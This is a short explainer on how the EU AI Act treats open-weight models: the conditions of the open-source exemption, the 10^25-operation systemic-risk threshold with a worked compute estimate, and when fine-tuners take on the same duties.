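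The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows open release and exempts some open models from part of its paperwork. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence that allows commercial use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active weight for each training token. A model that uses 50 billion weights at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, whether or not it publishes the weights.

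A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model is unlikely to take on these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm normally takes them on only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.
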